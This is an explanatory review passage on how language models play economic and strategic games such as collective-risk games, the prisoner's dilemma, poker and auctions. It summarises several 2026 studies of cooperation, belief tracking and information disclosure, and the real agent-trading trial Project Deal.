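The October 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues used the collective-risk game, in which six players must together contribute 120 units or risk losing their savings. Five models played 3,950 games, ten in each condition. The table shows games between copies of one model.

| Model | Contribution per player with no risk (out of 40) | Contribution per player, average at 10% and 90% risk | Games that reached the target, all risk levels |
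|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% |

At zero risk, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, even though a contribution then protects nobody and costs the giver money. At every positive risk, all the models except Grok 4.20 gave about an equal share of the target, even though the group does best if nobody gives when the risk is below 50%. Human groups playing by the same rules reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

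Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six players who do this contribute 108 units, 12 short of the 120-unit target.

When asked separately which strategy paid more at each risk level, three of the five models (all but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20) usually answered correctly, but they still gave almost the same amount at low and high risk. Extreme caution could explain giving at low risk, but not at zero risk.

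Huynh and colleagues then told the models that they were in a paid experiment and that only their own payoff mattered. With no risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite now gave almost nothing, while Grok 4.20 still gave 36.7 units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at 10% risk (7.7 units) to contributing an equal share at 90% (20.1 units).

The models responded to other players, but seldom in the most profitable way. In 1,000 games with scripted partners, they played optimally in 186, always in cases where contributing an equal share was best. With partners who always gave the maximum, Grok 4.20 contributed an average of 16.2 units after the target was safe. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this, since the prompt did not show the running total.

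Tests on groups of one model can also miss weaknesses that appear in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target. When a Qwen3-235B player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

### Cooperation in the last round

In Affonso's ten-round games, the players are told which round is last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, and suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself.

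Gemini's behavior has a simpler explanation. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed programs, with one trial per condition. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, so Gemini did not need a plan to pass as an unusual type.

Claude's 57% cooperation rate in the last round depends partly on how its partners played. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner had defected. Those rates alone would produce 57% if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in the ninth round, so Claude may have treated the last round like any other. Cooperating in the last round still departs from backward induction.

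Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the differences between small and advanced models may arise because the small ones also played one another. That cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's result, since the model cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its partner had cooperated.

### The same game in other numbers and languages

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the incentives in a game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, January 2026, later revised) tested whether language models play the same way when payoffs are scaled. Five models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with payoffs multiplied by one of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000 and prompts written in one of five languages. They played 10,000 games in all.

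| Model | Cooperation at the scale where it was lowest | Cooperation at the scale where it was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

A study that used only one scale could have ranked Grok 4.20 as either the least or the most cooperative of the five models, depending on the scale. The effect of scale also varied by language, and four of the five models were most sensitive to it in English. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts differed in more than language, because they listed the payoffs as penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward.

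Each prompt also told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated *more* if told they were selfish. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 did so at every scale.

Misreading the payoffs could produce this reversal. At the basic scale, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator 10. If a model treats these penalties as rewards, cooperating always yields more than defecting: 10 instead of 6 if the other player defects, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player cooperates. A selfish player would then cooperate, while a cooperative player would defect because mutual defection gives each player 6 instead of 2.

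Han and colleagues do not establish what caused the reversal, and misreading alone would not explain why scale matters. But misreading could lead a model to cooperate out of confused self-interest, and a measured cooperation rate would include those choices.

Some changes of wording have less effect. When Backmann and colleagues rewrote the prompts for two of their versions three times each, the morality scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

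### Guessing what a partner is like

A model's choices don't show whether it has understood its partner. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) argues this for repeated games, where even correctly predicting the partner's next move doesn't show that the model is tracking changes in the partner. Several studies from 2026 therefore examine models' beliefs as well as their choices.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat, Das and Dube studied one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in November 2026. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds, each against a partner with one of five hidden strategies, and could see the last ten rounds. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers measured how likely the model was to name each strategy.

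The model usually identified partners who always cooperated, then exploited them. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the remaining 23. It identified tit-for-tat less reliably, increasingly mistaking it for constant defection as mutual defections accumulated. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where its final answer was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

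Albrecht and colleagues' agent could have the same problem, because its own defections made a tit-for-tat partner look like a defector. Once ten rounds of mutual defection fill the visible history, the model cannot tell tit-for-tat from constant defection, however well it reasons. It would have to cooperate once and see how its partner responded.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (May 2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Some of their games are close to Harsanyi's because the opponent's possible types have different payoffs. The researchers trained simple statistical tools to read hidden facts about a game from the models' internal activity. Across 800 repeated games, 400 poker games and 230 rounds of a word game, these tools were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tasks.

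The models often failed to use this information. Acting optimally on what the tools recovered would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. A model can therefore contain useful information about a partner that is not reflected in its answers or choices.

In November 2026, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored three language models at every decision in five games with hidden information, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. The models (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo) had 12 to 14 billion parameters. They made about 1.2 million decisions in the main runs, which consisted of ten runs of 1,000 hands for each combination of model, game and opponent. At each decision, the researchers used a separate prompt to get the model's probabilities for what the opponent was hiding.

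Kingston and colleagues compared these answers with the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives against an equilibrium opponent. If the right answer is 50–50 and the model gives 75–25, its error is 0.25. The models' average errors were between 0.25 and 0.29. A program that always gave equal probabilities would have had an error of about 0.35, but one that never updated its starting beliefs would have had an error of roughly 0.2, lower than the models'.

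The models' actions were best replies to their own stated beliefs 39–53% of the time, compared with 36–38% for random play. In 10 of 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, the model's action never changed with the situation, although it should have. Some of this rigidity came from the settings, since slightly more randomness in the models' output reduced the number of completely rigid cases from 16 to 5 among the 46 combinations that could be checked.

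The prompts for actions also described the opponent differently from the prompts for beliefs, which could explain some of the mismatch. In all five games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the results concern the use of evidence and don't measure willingness to cooperate.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) gave nine models a score in the prompt for how similar their partner was to them. This made their task easier than that of Gauthier's constrained maximisers, who had to judge each other's dispositions from imperfect signs. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. A player who is sure that the other will choose as it does should cooperate. Similarity raised cooperation much less in public goods games with more than two players.

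### What happens when agents know more

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that traders with private values can miss worthwhile deals, so disclosure might help. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Copies of each model exchanged goods, bargained over a single item or took part in auctions, with instructions to maximise their own gains. Each model took part in 90 exchange markets and 30 auctions at each level of information. The bargaining games used 15 pairs of costs and values, with both starting roles and three time limits.

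In the exchanges and auctions, "partial" information means knowing how the others rank the goods or how their values and costs compare. "Full" information means knowing the exact numbers.

| Setting | Model | Possible gains achieved, partial information | Possible gains achieved, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Exchange | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
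| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

In the auctions, each buyer and seller named a single price without discussion. Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer's value is 60. If both know this, the seller may ask for 59 and the buyer may offer 41, and they miss a deal that would have benefited both. Any price from 40 to 60 is an equilibrium if both name it, so even with full information they still have to choose the same one.

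Erdogan and colleagues scored bargaining outcomes as 1 for an equal division of the gains and 0 for no agreement. A 90–10 division scores 0.36. With up to six messages, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Under partial information, both sides learned only whether a worthwhile deal existed.

The researchers chose what to disclose, although agents could reveal more in conversation during exchanges and bargaining. The results therefore give only indirect evidence about whether a model would choose to reveal its type, but they suggest that the choice should depend on who the other player is. Agents also could not make the conditional commitments that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed, which would let an agent reveal a number only to a partner committed not to exploit it.

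### Familiar games and invented stakes

A model trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma may repeat a textbook answer instead of working one out. Affonso labeled the options with random letters, and Chaipat and colleagues left out the game's name, but a model can still recognize the game from its rules and payoffs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models whose cooperation declined over time mentioned Nash equilibrium strategies 32 percentage points more often than models whose cooperation increased.

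Prompts can suggest the cooperative answer too. Huynh and colleagues' standard prompt contained two hints at an equal split. When they removed the hints, Qwen3-235B's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. The model now reached the target but earned less, because it gave far more than necessary.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The sentence that reduced giving at zero risk mentioned both a paid experiment and the player's own payoff, so either could have caused the change. People in laboratory experiments earn real money, whereas a model's payoffs are only numbers in a prompt. If the prompt says to maximise them, a selfish choice may only reflect that instruction. If it gives no goal, as in Backmann and colleagues' study, the model has to infer how much they matter.

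Stories add to this difficulty. In Weibull's terms, a table of company profits is only a game protocol, because it leaves out the players' preferences. A model that values users' privacy may not face a prisoner's dilemma. Its higher cooperation in the privacy story could show that it cares about users, or only that it recognises the answer that a prompt about privacy seems to call for.

### Agents acting for real people

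There is very little published evidence about how AI agents treat one another in real use. Erdogan and colleagues describe the clearest case, Project Deal, which Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025. About seventy people told Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, then left the agents to negotiate. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the participants later exchanged the goods.

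These agents traded real possessions under real private limits on price. But the participants were Anthropic employees, who could expect to see each other again, and all the agents were versions of Claude. People brought the goods themselves, so the agents never had to decide whether to keep a promise after the other side had kept its side of the deal.
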